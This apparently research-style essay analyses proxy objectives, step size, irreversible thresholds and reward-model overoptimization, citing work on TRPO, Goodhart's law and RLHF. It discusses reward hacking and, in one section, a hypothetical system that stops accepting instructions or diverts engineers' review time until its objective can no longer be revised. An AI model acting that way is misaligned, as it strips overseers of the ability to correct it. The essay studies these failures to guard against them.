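Suppose the service starts at $(6, 8)$ again, with true utility $x + y$ and $x$ as the named attribute. This time $y$ measures the health of the community that supplies the content. If $y$ falls below 7.5, many contributors leave for good, and the limit on $x^2 + y^2$ drops permanently from 100 to 49. The state reaches this threshold after moving 0.79, at about $(6.61, 7.5)$, where utility is 14.11. Once $y$ falls any further, the state exceeds the new limit and the service has to shrink. The best state left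 is $(4.95, 4.95)$, with a utility of 9.90, so no later proxy can restore the 14 that the service began with.

The threshold lowers utility by only about 4.2, but within two days the total loss is greater than the total loss from the cliff with steps of 0.1.

Smaller steps only delay the crossing, as they did with the cliff, and the best utility reachable afterwards is 9.90 whatever the step size. With steps of 0.01, the designer gets seventy-nine reviews before the crossing, but at each review the service is slightly better than at the last.

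A better proxy would not have helped either. If the designer had named both attributes at the correct exchange rate, the proxy would have equaled true utility, and the system would have headed for the peak at $(7.07, 7.07)$. That path also takes $y$ below the threshold of 7.5, which the proxy would omit because it describes only what the human wants.

Stopping just short of the threshold yields a utility of 14.114, only 0.028 below the peak of 14.142. The designer should stop if the chance of a threshold like this one before the peak is more than about 1 in 150.

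### Arguments that need a way back

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same constraint function $C$ throughout, so a feasible state stays feasible. Theorem 3 compares the end of an interval with its beginning, so it doesn't require the system to return to an earlier state. But it does assume that $C$ is the same at both times, so its guarantee holds only up to the nearest threshold. From $(6, 8)$, that distance is 0.79 instead of 2.84.

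The arguments about many rounds depend much more on the system being able to return to an earlier state. A fixed step of 0.5 was harmless because the system could overshoot the peak and come back. The trust-region rule, which lengthens or shortens the step according to past results, recovered from a first step of 4. With the threshold, that first step would permanently cap utility at 9.90. Some policies likewise fail to recover from an oversized update in training. Neth advises stopping when things get worse and then building a better proxy. Stopping still prevents further losses, but a better proxy can no longer recover what the service has lost.

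Even Proposition 5 requires a fixed constraint. It guarantees that revision reaches an optimum if the system also keeps the unmentioned attributes unchanged. As long as two attributes differ in sensitivity, some trade between them raises utility, so the process can settle only at an optimum. After a step crosses the threshold, the same argument applies to the smaller feasible set, and the process converges to 9.90.

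### When the damage shows late

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe their speed limit as requiring the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to react. If damage takes time to appear, people react later, so the limit has to be lower.

Suppose the damage shows only $d$ intervals after the crossing. (Here $d$ is a number of intervals, whereas in the proof of Theorem 3 it was a distance.) Between the last revision before the crossing and the first one at which anyone can respond, the system can take $1 + d$ steps. The distance that has to stay within safe limits is therefore

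$$h \times (1 + d).$$

Step size matters most when the permanent damage depends on how far the state goes past the threshold. Suppose that each 0.1 by which $y$ falls below 7.5 permanently lowers the limit by 10, instead of the limit dropping once to 49. If the designer sees the damage at the next review and turns back, the best available utility is 14.08 with a step of 0.1 and 13.01 with a step of 1. Small steps help here because they limit the overshoot.

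A delay of two intervals removes that advantage. With steps of 0.1, the last review before the crossing comes at a distance of 0.7, and the system moves another 0.3 before anyone can respond. By then it has travelled 1.0, so the best available utility is 13.01, the same as with a single step of 1 and no delay.

More frequent reviews do little to help when the delay is a fixed length of time. If the damage takes a time $\ell$ to appear, then $d = \ell / t$ and the distance becomes

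$$h \times (1 + d) = v \times (t + \ell).$$

With weekly reviews, a four-week delay and a speed of 1 unit per week, the system can travel 5 units before a review corrects it. Daily reviews reduce this only to about 4.1 units, and hourly reviews still leave it slightly above 4. Halving the speed halves all of these distances, so when the delay is long, slowing the system helps much more than reviewing it more often.

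### Thresholds that nobody can locate

Economists have studied similar problems in which a manager gains by pushing a resource or the climate further but does not know where the threshold is. Their advice depends heavily on whether the manager can tell after crossing it.

In the simplest case, the manager finds out at once that a step has crossed the threshold. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, consider an aquifer that refills naturally while someone pumps water from it. If the water falls below an unknown level, an event such as saltwater intrusion makes the aquifer useless. Since the event is immediate, every level the water has reached without triggering it must be safe.

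If the manager knew the threshold, the best plan would lead to a single steady level from any starting point. When the threshold is uncertain, that level becomes a range. Inside the range, the manager should pump only as much as flows in, even though pumping more would be worthwhile if there were no risk. In Tsur and Zemel's worked example, the range covers just over 40% of the levels from which a manager who knew the threshold would draw the water down.

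At the edge of the range, the gain from going slightly further equals the expected loss, which is the chance that the threshold lies just ahead multiplied by the future value the aquifer would otherwise have provided.

The same reasoning gives a stopping point for the recommendation service. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 5% chance of a threshold between $y = 7$ and $y = 8$, with every position equally likely, and that crossing it would cut the limit to 49. Moving the service from $(6, 8)$ toward the peak is worth the risk until about $(6.36, 7.71)$. At any point between there and the peak, the designer should leave the service where it is. If the designer were certain that a threshold lay between 7 and 8, they should not move the service at all.

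In Tsur and Zemel's model, the chance of having triggered the event depends only on the lowest level the water has reached, so a hundred small steps down to that level carry the same risk as one large step. Until the event happens, the manager learns only that it has not happened yet, which the plan already takes into account. The manager could therefore choose the stopping point at the start and skip the reviews.

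A run of safe steps also doesn't show that the next one is safe. If a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 7 and 8, the chance that lowering $y$ by 0.1 will cross it is 10% at $y = 8$. The chance rises to 20% at 7.5 and 50% at 7.2, because each safe step narrows the range where the threshold could be.

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, apply a similar idea to climate policy. Their policymaker learns about the threshold by observing how the climate responds in each period. Crossing it changes how the climate behaves from then on, and the loss comes from having to respond to the new dynamics. This is closer to the recommendation service, which continues under a tighter limit, than to an aquifer that becomes useless. In their simulations, the possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax by a growing amount over time and lowers the best peak temperature by up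 to 0.5°C.

### When silence proves little

Immediate detection is a poor assumption for many systems, and *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) drops it. The paper compares a planner to a skater moving out over thinner and thinner ice, who can still turn back towards the shore after the ice cracks but before it breaks. In the model, though, the planner can't see the crack, only the catastrophe that follows after a random delay, so a quiet period does not prove that the present position is safe.

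Liski and Salanié call the probability that past moves have already triggered a catastrophe the *legacy of the past*. If $F$ is the probability that the threshold lies within the range already tried, and $p$ is the probability of having seen no catastrophe by now, the legacy is

$$\pi = 1 - \frac{1 - F}{p}.$$

Suppose the designer thought there was a 5% chance that the stretch the service has just crossed contained a threshold, and that damage takes ten weeks on average to show. The legacy, which is the chance that the service has already crossed a threshold without the damage showing yet, starts at 5%. Under the random delay that Liski and Salanié assume, it falls to 1.9% after ten weeks without damage and to about 0.3% after thirty. If the service keeps moving into untried territory, new risk replaces the old as it fades. The designer can therefore learn where the threshold is from gradual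 movement only if the movement is slow compared with the delay. If a system crossed the whole stretch in two weeks, weekly reviews would reveal almost nothing in time.

What a worried planner should do next is less obvious. One might expect a higher legacy to call for more caution, but Liski and Salanié show that it can call for less. In the case where the planner should keep increasing the stock and then stop, the stopping point satisfies

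$$\text{gain from going further} = \beta\big[(1 - \pi)\,\lambda D + \pi D'\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance, per unit of further movement, that the threshold lies just ahead. $D$ is the loss from a catastrophe, $D'$ is how much that loss grows with each further unit, and $\beta$ discounts the loss because it comes later. Only the first term counts if the planner is sure that nothing has been triggered, and only the second counts if a catastrophe is certainly on its way, since the planner can no longer avoid it.

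A higher legacy makes the planner bolder when going further would add little to the damage. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, and illustrate it with a pandemic that could overwhelm the health system. In one simulation, a planner who puts a high weight on the economy starts from an infection level of 32, and would stop at 50 if no collapse had been triggered and at 110 if one were certain to come. In a related model of carbon emissions, a high enough legacy makes it best to keep emitting without limit, which makes the catastrophe certain.

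When the damage grows quickly with the stock, a higher legacy calls for reducing the stock. For example, a planner who puts more weight on preventing deaths and starts from an infection level of 230 begins with a complete lockdown. As time passes without a collapse, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming and lets infections return to 230, but no higher. A higher legacy lengthens the lockdown but doesn't change the level at which infections settle.

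In the example of the recommendation service with a single drop to 49, a designer who was certain of having crossed the threshold would have reason to be fatalistic. The drop is the same wherever the state is when it comes, so the designer would do best to continue to the peak and benefit from the higher utility until then. I would be wary of a designer who reasoned this way about a real AI system.

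 The argument requires confidence that going further cannot deepen the loss, and in the example where the limit fell by degrees, it did.

### Requiring a way back

Another approach is to forbid any move that the system cannot undo. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) takes this approach, extending SafeOpt's kind of certification to a learner that has to travel between states, such as a rover. The learner enters a new state only if it can certify that the state is safe and that a safe path leads back to states already known to be safe. Without the second condition, the rover might drive into a safe crater with no safe route out.

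This rule would protect the service if the designer knew that crossing 7.5 prevents a return. But Turchetta and colleagues assume that the learner knows where each move leads and has to discover only which states are safe. A designer who doesn't know the threshold doesn't know whether the return move will still work.

The designer could test whether each step is reversible by having the system take it, go back, and then take it again. With steps of 0.1 and no delay, the first seven returns would succeed and the eighth would fail. Each successful return shows that the last step was reversible, but the designer would learn that the eighth step is irreversible only after the system had taken it. If damage appears late, even a successful return is weak evidence that the step was reversible.

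Crossing a threshold and then reversing the step is more informative when the designer can first try it on a small, separate group of users. Such a trial could reveal that contributors leave for good, and would do much less harm than crossing the threshold with the whole service. This works only if the small group behaves like the large one, and a departure that spreads from user to user may not start in a small group at all.

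### Losing the ability to revise

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point to one threshold that would defeat the whole method: the human losing the ability to adjust the proxy. They call preserving interactivity "key to this solution" and warn that the robot must not hinder this ability. If the human loses it, the feasible states may be the same as before, but the human can no longer direct the system towards any of them, and the system pursues its last objective to the end.

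In the two-attribute service, that end is $(10, 0)$, with a utility of 10. The loss of control would be hard to notice at first because $x$ is the right attribute to name at $(6, 8)$, and utility keeps rising until the state has moved 1.42. With steps of 0.1, a designer who stops when another step would no longer help sends OFF after fourteen rounds. If the system stopped accepting instructions in the first round, the first thirteen reviews would not reveal it, because the designer would have kept the same proxy at each one anyway.

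The efficiency assumption does not rule out such a step. Suppose engineers spend part of their time reviewing the service and keeping the off switch working. A system that moved some of that time to raising revenue would waste nothing, so the trade could be efficient. The human's ranking of attributes might not prevent it either. Losing an hour of review time does little harm while plenty remains, so review capacity can have a low sensitivity until too little is left to change the proxy.

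It therefore makes sense to treat the ability to revise as a fixed requirement instead of ranking it against revenue or quality. The designer knows about this attribute in advance, unlike the attributes nobody has thought of, and can test it directly by occasionally changing the proxy or sending OFF when there is no other reason to. A review at which the human keeps the proxy does not test whether the human could have changed it. For this threshold, the relevant step is the distance the system can move between successful tests of control, which may be much longer than the distance between reviews.

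## Measuring a step by the change in behaviour

In the examples so far, a step has been a distance in the world. Engineers who train an AI system usually instead limit how far an update moves the system's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions or outputs. A small change in policy can still cause a large change in the world.

A policy gives each possible action a probability. The usual measure of how far a new policy $P$ has moved from an old one $Q$ is the KL divergence,

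$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

which is zero when the two are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the recommendation service decides each day whether to send each user an alert that makes the recipient leave for good. The old policy sends it with probability 0.001 and the new one with probability 0.005. The KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats per day, because the two policies do the same thing on almost every day. After a year, though, the old policy would have kept 69% of its users and the new one 16%. The change is easy to miss in the average divergence per decision, but it shows up in the sum over all the days that a user stays, which is about 0.7 nats.

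*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy doses insulin, and the proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy trained on this proxy tends to give slightly less insulin than the original policy in any given situation, so their individual decisions look similar. But the small differences accumulate, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

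### Occupancy measures

An *occupancy measure* captures what the average per decision leaves out. It records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later moments count for less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries add up to 1. In the alerts example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ per day, the share of the occupancy measure that falls after the user has left rises from 9% to 33%.

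If a reward $R(s,a)$ depends only on the current state and action, the policy's average discounted reward is the sum of $\mu(s,a)R(s,a)$ over all states and actions. This holds for both the proxy and the true reward.

### Conservative policy iteration and TRPO

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to raise its expected total reward. The *advantage* of an action is the gain in expected total reward from taking that action once and then returning to the old policy, instead of following the old policy throughout.

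A new policy's total reward equals the old total plus the advantages of the new policy's choices, added up over the states that the new policy visits. Engineers only have data on the states that the old policy visited, so they estimate the new total by adding up the advantages over those states instead. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that this estimate is good when the two policies are similar, because similar policies visit similar states. A small enough change that raises the estimate therefore also raises the actual reward, but this argument alone doesn't establish how small the change must be, and neither does Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 3.

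Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, answered that question with an algorithm called *conservative policy iteration*. Instead of switching to a promising new policy, the system follows it with probability $w$ and keeps to the old one otherwise. Let $G$ be the estimated gain from switching completely, and let $a_{\max}$ be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's choices in any state. In a slightly simplified form, the bound is

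$$J_{\text{new}} \ \ge\ J_{\text{old}} + wG - \frac{2\gamma\, a_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,w^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. The gain is proportional to the step and the possible loss to its square, as in the proof of Theorem 3.

The denominator makes the safe step very short for systems that plan far ahead. Suppose $a_{\max}$ is 1 and the new policy's choices have an average advantage of 0.5 in the states the old policy visits. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound guarantees a gain for any $w$ below 0.028. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the planning horizon is about ten times as long, and $w$ has to be below 0.0025. The limit is tighter because a small change in behaviour has more time to carry the system into unfamiliar states.

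*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound from mixtures to any pair of policies. Its penalty is a constant times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in probabilities, so the penalty still grows faster than the gain. If the system always picks the policy with the highest estimated reward minus penalty, its reward never falls, because keeping the old policy scores exactly the old reward.

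Schulman and colleagues note that this penalty would make steps very small in practice. Their working algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence to $\delta$, and the reward still tends to rise from one update to the next. This algorithm no longer guarantees a gain, but *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) show that $\delta$ still bounds the worst possible loss. The bound is proportional to the square root of $\delta$, so cutting $\delta$ to a hundredth cuts the bound to a tenth. The Lipschitz bound $Kh$ on the loss from a steep slope gives the same kind of assurance.

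*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the bound to language models and notes that it holds for the KL divergence in either direction. But the original guarantees assume that the system evaluates its policies exactly. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), errors in approximating policy values can corrupt updates even with unlimited data, and no earlier version of conservative policy iteration kept its guarantee at each step when values were approximated.

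A more basic limitation for an incomplete objective is that the bound protects only the reward that the system is optimizing. Suppose engineers train the two-attribute service to raise $x$, and it goes from $(6, 8)$ to $(10, 0)$ in many small updates. The proxy rises with every update, as the theorem guarantees, while true utility falls from 14 to 10. Limiting the policy's movement does restrict how much a bounded, omitted reward can fall in one update, but the next update can reduce it by as much again.

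### When the true reward is linear

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures the step as a distance between occupancy measures. Every reward is a linear function of occupancy. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupancy measures fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. Neither the utility nor the constraint is curved, so curvature no longer limits the step.

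Suppose training starts inside this solid and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises all the way to the first face, however far away that face is. There the path has to turn and follow the face, and after a turn the true reward may start to fall.

The linearity requires the state to contain everything that affects value. For example, each further news video in a feed is worth less to a user, so the state has to record how many the user has already seen. This replaces the curvature that limited the step in earlier examples with a much larger set of states.

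Theorem 1 gives an exact test for a move from policy $A$ to policy $B$. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, a measure of how differently the two can rank policies. Then the move cannot lower true reward if

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(B) - J_{\text{proxy}}(A)}{\text{distance from } A \text{ to } B} \ \ge\ \sin\theta \times \|R_{\text{proxy}}\|,$$

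where $\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|$ is the most proxy reward that a unit of distance could bring if no face were in the way. If the ratio is any lower, the move makes at least one of the possible true rewards fall.

If the move is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most $\varphi + \theta$. True reward can fall only if this angle exceeds 90°, so it cannot fall when $\varphi + \theta \le 90°$. This condition is equivalent to $\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta$, where $\cos\varphi$ is the proxy gain per unit of distance as a share of its maximum.

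With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, the system can continue as long as the proxy rises at least half as fast as it could without obstacles. A face that turns the path 50 degrees away from the proxy leaves 0.64 of the unobstructed rate, so the move is safe. If the next face turns the path 70 degrees away, the share drops to 0.34 and the system should stop, although the proxy is still rising. On the same scale, continuing would lower the true reward by 0.17 per unit of distance if it lies 30 degrees from the proxy on the side away from the path. It would raise the true reward by 0.77 if it lies 30 degrees toward the path, so stopping can give up a large gain.

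When training follows the steepest path, the ratio never increases. Stopping before the first move that fails the test then gives the best worst-case true reward of any policy on that path. (The paper's printed pseudocode reverses the inequality and would usually stop at the start, but the corollary has it the right way round.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They generated pairs of rewards at random, blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward, and optimized the proxies harder and harder. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the agent was short-sighted. The number of states made no significant difference.

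With early stopping, no drop occurred in any case, apart from 320 data points that numerical errors spoiled. The price was an average loss of between 10% and 44% of true reward, depending on the environment:

| Environment | Average loss from early stopping | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 36–37% |
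| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The median for random networks is low because early stopping hardly reduced true reward in half of those runs, though it reduced it a great deal in some others. In a few runs it increased true reward, by as much as 62%.

These results depend on a valid bound on the angle. The experimenters had created both rewards, so they could calculate the angle. A designer would have to estimate it, for example by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour. If the estimate is too low, early stopping may not prevent any of the damage. If it is too high, the system will stop sooner than necessary but remain safe.

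### Refining the reward when the test fails

In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues turn the test into a revision loop. The system pursues its current proxy until the next move would fail the test. It then requests a better proxy with a smaller bound on the angle, and repeats the request until a move passes and it can continue. Revisions therefore happen when the remaining uncertainty about the reward starts to matter, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's loop they happen at fixed intervals. The system needs no speed limit as long as it waits for each new proxy before moving again.

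The appendix has a proof but no experiment. According to the proof, the procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the bound on the angle shrinks to zero. But the procedure as printed can stop too early, because it ends when the current proxy cannot rise any further, and this may happen while that proxy is still wrong.

For example, let $x$ and $y$ be the chances that the service shows a news video to users in each of two equally large groups. The proxy is $0.34x + 0.94y$, the true reward is $-0.57x + 0.82y$, and the designer knows that the angle between them is under 60 degrees. Starting from $(0.9, 0.1)$, the system increases both $x$ and $y$ until $x$ reaches 1, and then increases $y$ alone. Both moves pass the test, and true reward rises from $-0.43$ to 0.25. The procedure ends at $(1, 1)$ because the proxy has reached its maximum, although true reward would be 0.82 at $(0,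 1)$. The designer can fix this by also asking for a better proxy whenever the current one is at its maximum.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

An angle that covers every possible policy is hard to estimate because it depends on behaviour that nobody has seen. Laidlaw and colleagues instead start from a *base policy*, such as the system before optimization. They assume only that the proxy and true reward have a correlation $\rho > 0$ across the states and actions this policy produces, so the proxy may be completely wrong elsewhere.

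They measure the step by the *chi-squared divergence* between occupancy measures,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_{\text{new}}(s,a) - \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}.$$

Because of the division by $\mu_{\text{base}}$, moving towards behaviour that was rare under the base policy counts as a long step. If the new policy does something that the base policy never did, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee. Otherwise,

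$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy.

To see why, suppose both rewards are scaled to have standard deviation 1. Subtracting $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy leaves the part that the true reward does not explain, which has variance $1-\rho^2$. A change of policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the unexplained part can add at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy's average. Any further gain must come from the true reward.

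This is Karwowski and colleagues' test with a different measure of distance. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ is the sine of that angle. The bound is positive when the proxy gain per unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ exceeds that sine. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy gain must exceed 60% of the largest gain possible for that distance for the bound to be positive.

In some problems no policy makes the bound positive, for example when the base policy is already the best for the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

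In their construction for a correlation of 0.5, two thirds of the service's visitors are new, and the service shows each of them video A or video B with equal probability. Video A has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, and video B has a true reward of $-1$ and a proxy reward of 0. For returning visitors, the true reward is 0 and the proxy reward is $-1$ whatever the service does. Always showing A to new visitors raises true reward by 0.82 standard deviations. The bound guarantees only that true reward will not fall by more than about 0.60 standard deviations.

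A shorter step would not help, because if the service shows A only slightly more often, the proxy gain and the penalty shrink in the same proportion and the bound stays negative. The bound is negative because the proxy varies between new and returning visitors for reasons the policy cannot influence, which lowers the correlation. A designer could improve the guarantee by removing that variation from the proxy.

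### Limits on actions and limits on occupancy

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the divergence between action probabilities can give a guarantee like theirs in general. For a very broad family of such penalties, they construct a problem in which a policy scores higher than the base policy even after the penalty but earns less true reward. The construction resembles the alerts example, in that the new policy doubles a small chance of moving to a state from which it cannot return.

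Their experiments compare the two kinds of limit in the glucose simulator and two others. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, and a policy that optimizes it without limit makes cars block the on-ramps so that the highway flows freely. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political damage that some decisions cause. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

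| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Proxy with no limit | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| Proxy with chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

The penalty on occupancy recovers most of the gain from training on the true reward in the glucose simulator, but only about a ninth of it in the pandemic simulator. The penalty on actions recovers none of the gain in the glucose simulator. These figures use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, which a designer who could not measure true reward would have trouble finding. The occupancy penalty is also harder to use, since the experimenters had to train a second network to estimate the divergence.

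Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two divergences are equal for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt. They expect the divergences to differ as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use. But even an occupancy measure covers only the states that the training problem includes. If those states are strings of text, two policies with similar occupancy can still have very different effects on the people who read the text.

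### Rare outputs with extreme scores

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A reward model learns from people's judgements, and the language model learns to score highly on it, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Developers hope that the reward model stays accurate as long as the language model stays close to the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the reward model's accuracy can fail even when the KL divergence is arbitrarily small.

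If the score is true utility plus an error, the effect of a KL limit depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If it is, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The policy does this by producing outputs with enormous errors on rare occasions. Suppose errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the original model, for any $t$ above 1. The new policy makes errors above some large $t$ more common and otherwise behaves as before:

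| Size of error, $t$ | New frequency | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 0.003 | 10,000,000,000 |

The score rises in proportion to $t$, but KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more common the outputs have become. If errors followed a normal distribution instead, a divergence of 0.003 nats could raise the average by at most 0.08 standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence detects these policies, which supports Laidlaw and colleagues' preference for it.

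"Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it does great harm. If true utility is light-tailed, a small KL divergence cannot change its average by much, so users are about as well off as before even though the score rises greatly. More worryingly, the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. If the worst outputs are harmful enough, a policy within any KL limit can do arbitrarily large harm on average by producing them once in many thousands of responses.

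Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true utility are independent and light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Raising the score then raises both error and true utility, so a long step is better than a short one. This result relies on independence. They give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility, but their spread depends on that level, and choosing outputs with ever higher scores does not make true utility grow without limit.

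The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. One model's scores for 16,000 responses generated by a language model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores. Using the best text they found for 1% of responses would change the model's behaviour by about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so this text did not offer a way to raise the score much with a small change in behaviour. However, they tested only two fairly small open models and could not search all possible text.

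Even with heavy-tailed errors, training may not find these policies, because other policies can also score well. Developers can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. A trading system with a capped reward, for example, would stop distinguishing large losses from ruinous ones.

### How the four results compare

| Result | Measure of the step | What people must know | Are long steps allowed? |
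|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration and TRPO | Change in action probabilities | Advantages under the reward being optimized | No, the penalty outgrows the gain |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Distance between occupancy measures | A bound on the angle between proxy and true reward | Yes, if the proxy rises fast enough for the distance |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures | The correlation under the base policy | Yes, on the same condition, if the base policy already does everything the new one does |
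| Kwa and colleagues | KL divergence from the original model | How heavy the tail of the errors is, and whether errors are independent of utility | Yes with light-tailed, independent errors; otherwise even a short step may fail |

Short steps help in conservative policy iteration for the same reason as in Theorem 3. They don't help in the tests of Karwowski and of Laidlaw, because gain and penalty both shrink in proportion to the distance. Halving a bad step halves the net loss but doesn't turn it into a gain, so the result of these tests depends on the step's direction and not its length. To use them, the designer must know something about how the proxy relates to the true reward, which TRPO doesn't require.

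The policy from which change is measured also matters. TRPO measures each update from the policy just before it, so a hundred small updates can add up to a large change. Laidlaw and colleagues measure from a fixed base policy, which limits the total change, but their theorem allows any policy to be the base. After one round of optimization, designers could collect fresh judgements of the new policy's behaviour, build a new proxy, estimate its correlation with those judgements, and use the new policy as the next base. Each round would then have its own guarantee relative to the previous one, as long as the judgements reflected what people value.

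## Evidence from systems whose objectives were revised in rounds

Developers of language models collect fresh judgements and rebuild the proxy between rounds of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to score highly on it. As training goes on, the responses become less like the ones people judged. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reward model then becomes unreliable at high scores, because it was trained on the initial model's mostly low-scoring responses. In iterated RLHF, people therefore judge responses from the updated model, and developers retrain the reward model before training the language model again.

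In the terms used so far, the reward model is the proxy, retraining it is the revision, and the distance the policy moves in one round is the step. The match is imperfect in several ways:

- Nobody chooses which attributes the reward model includes. It can depend on any feature of a text and be slightly wrong about all of them, so the human cannot simply name the most sensitive attributes.
- Researchers measure the step in nats, and a small KL divergence can go with a large change in the world.
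- Developers often restart each round from the original policy, whereas the state in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's loop continues from where it was.
- Nobody relies on a model's responses while it is still in training, so a bad round wastes computing time but does not harm users.

Experiments on RLHF can therefore show how quickly a proxy goes out of date and whether replacing it helps, but they do not test Theorem 3 directly.

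### How true reward changes with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before a fixed reward model stops being a good guide. Human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its score, the *gold* reward, stands for true utility. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and optimized language models against these proxies. The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising.

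Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold reward followed one of two formulas, depending on the method of optimization:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n\text{ sampling}, \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its formula has the same shape as the bound in the proof of Theorem 3, so the peak is halfway to the break-even point. Under reinforcement learning the decline is gentler, and the break-even point is about 2.7 times as far away as the peak, or 7.4 times as far when measured in nats.

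Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the data they used would be weak evidence for the formulas. But they chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer improves them. They compare this to a proxy that omits relevant features, and note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy examples produce very similar curves.

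The rise and fall also appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) gives stronger evidence because it measures whether an agent completes its task. The success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the learned reward kept rising.

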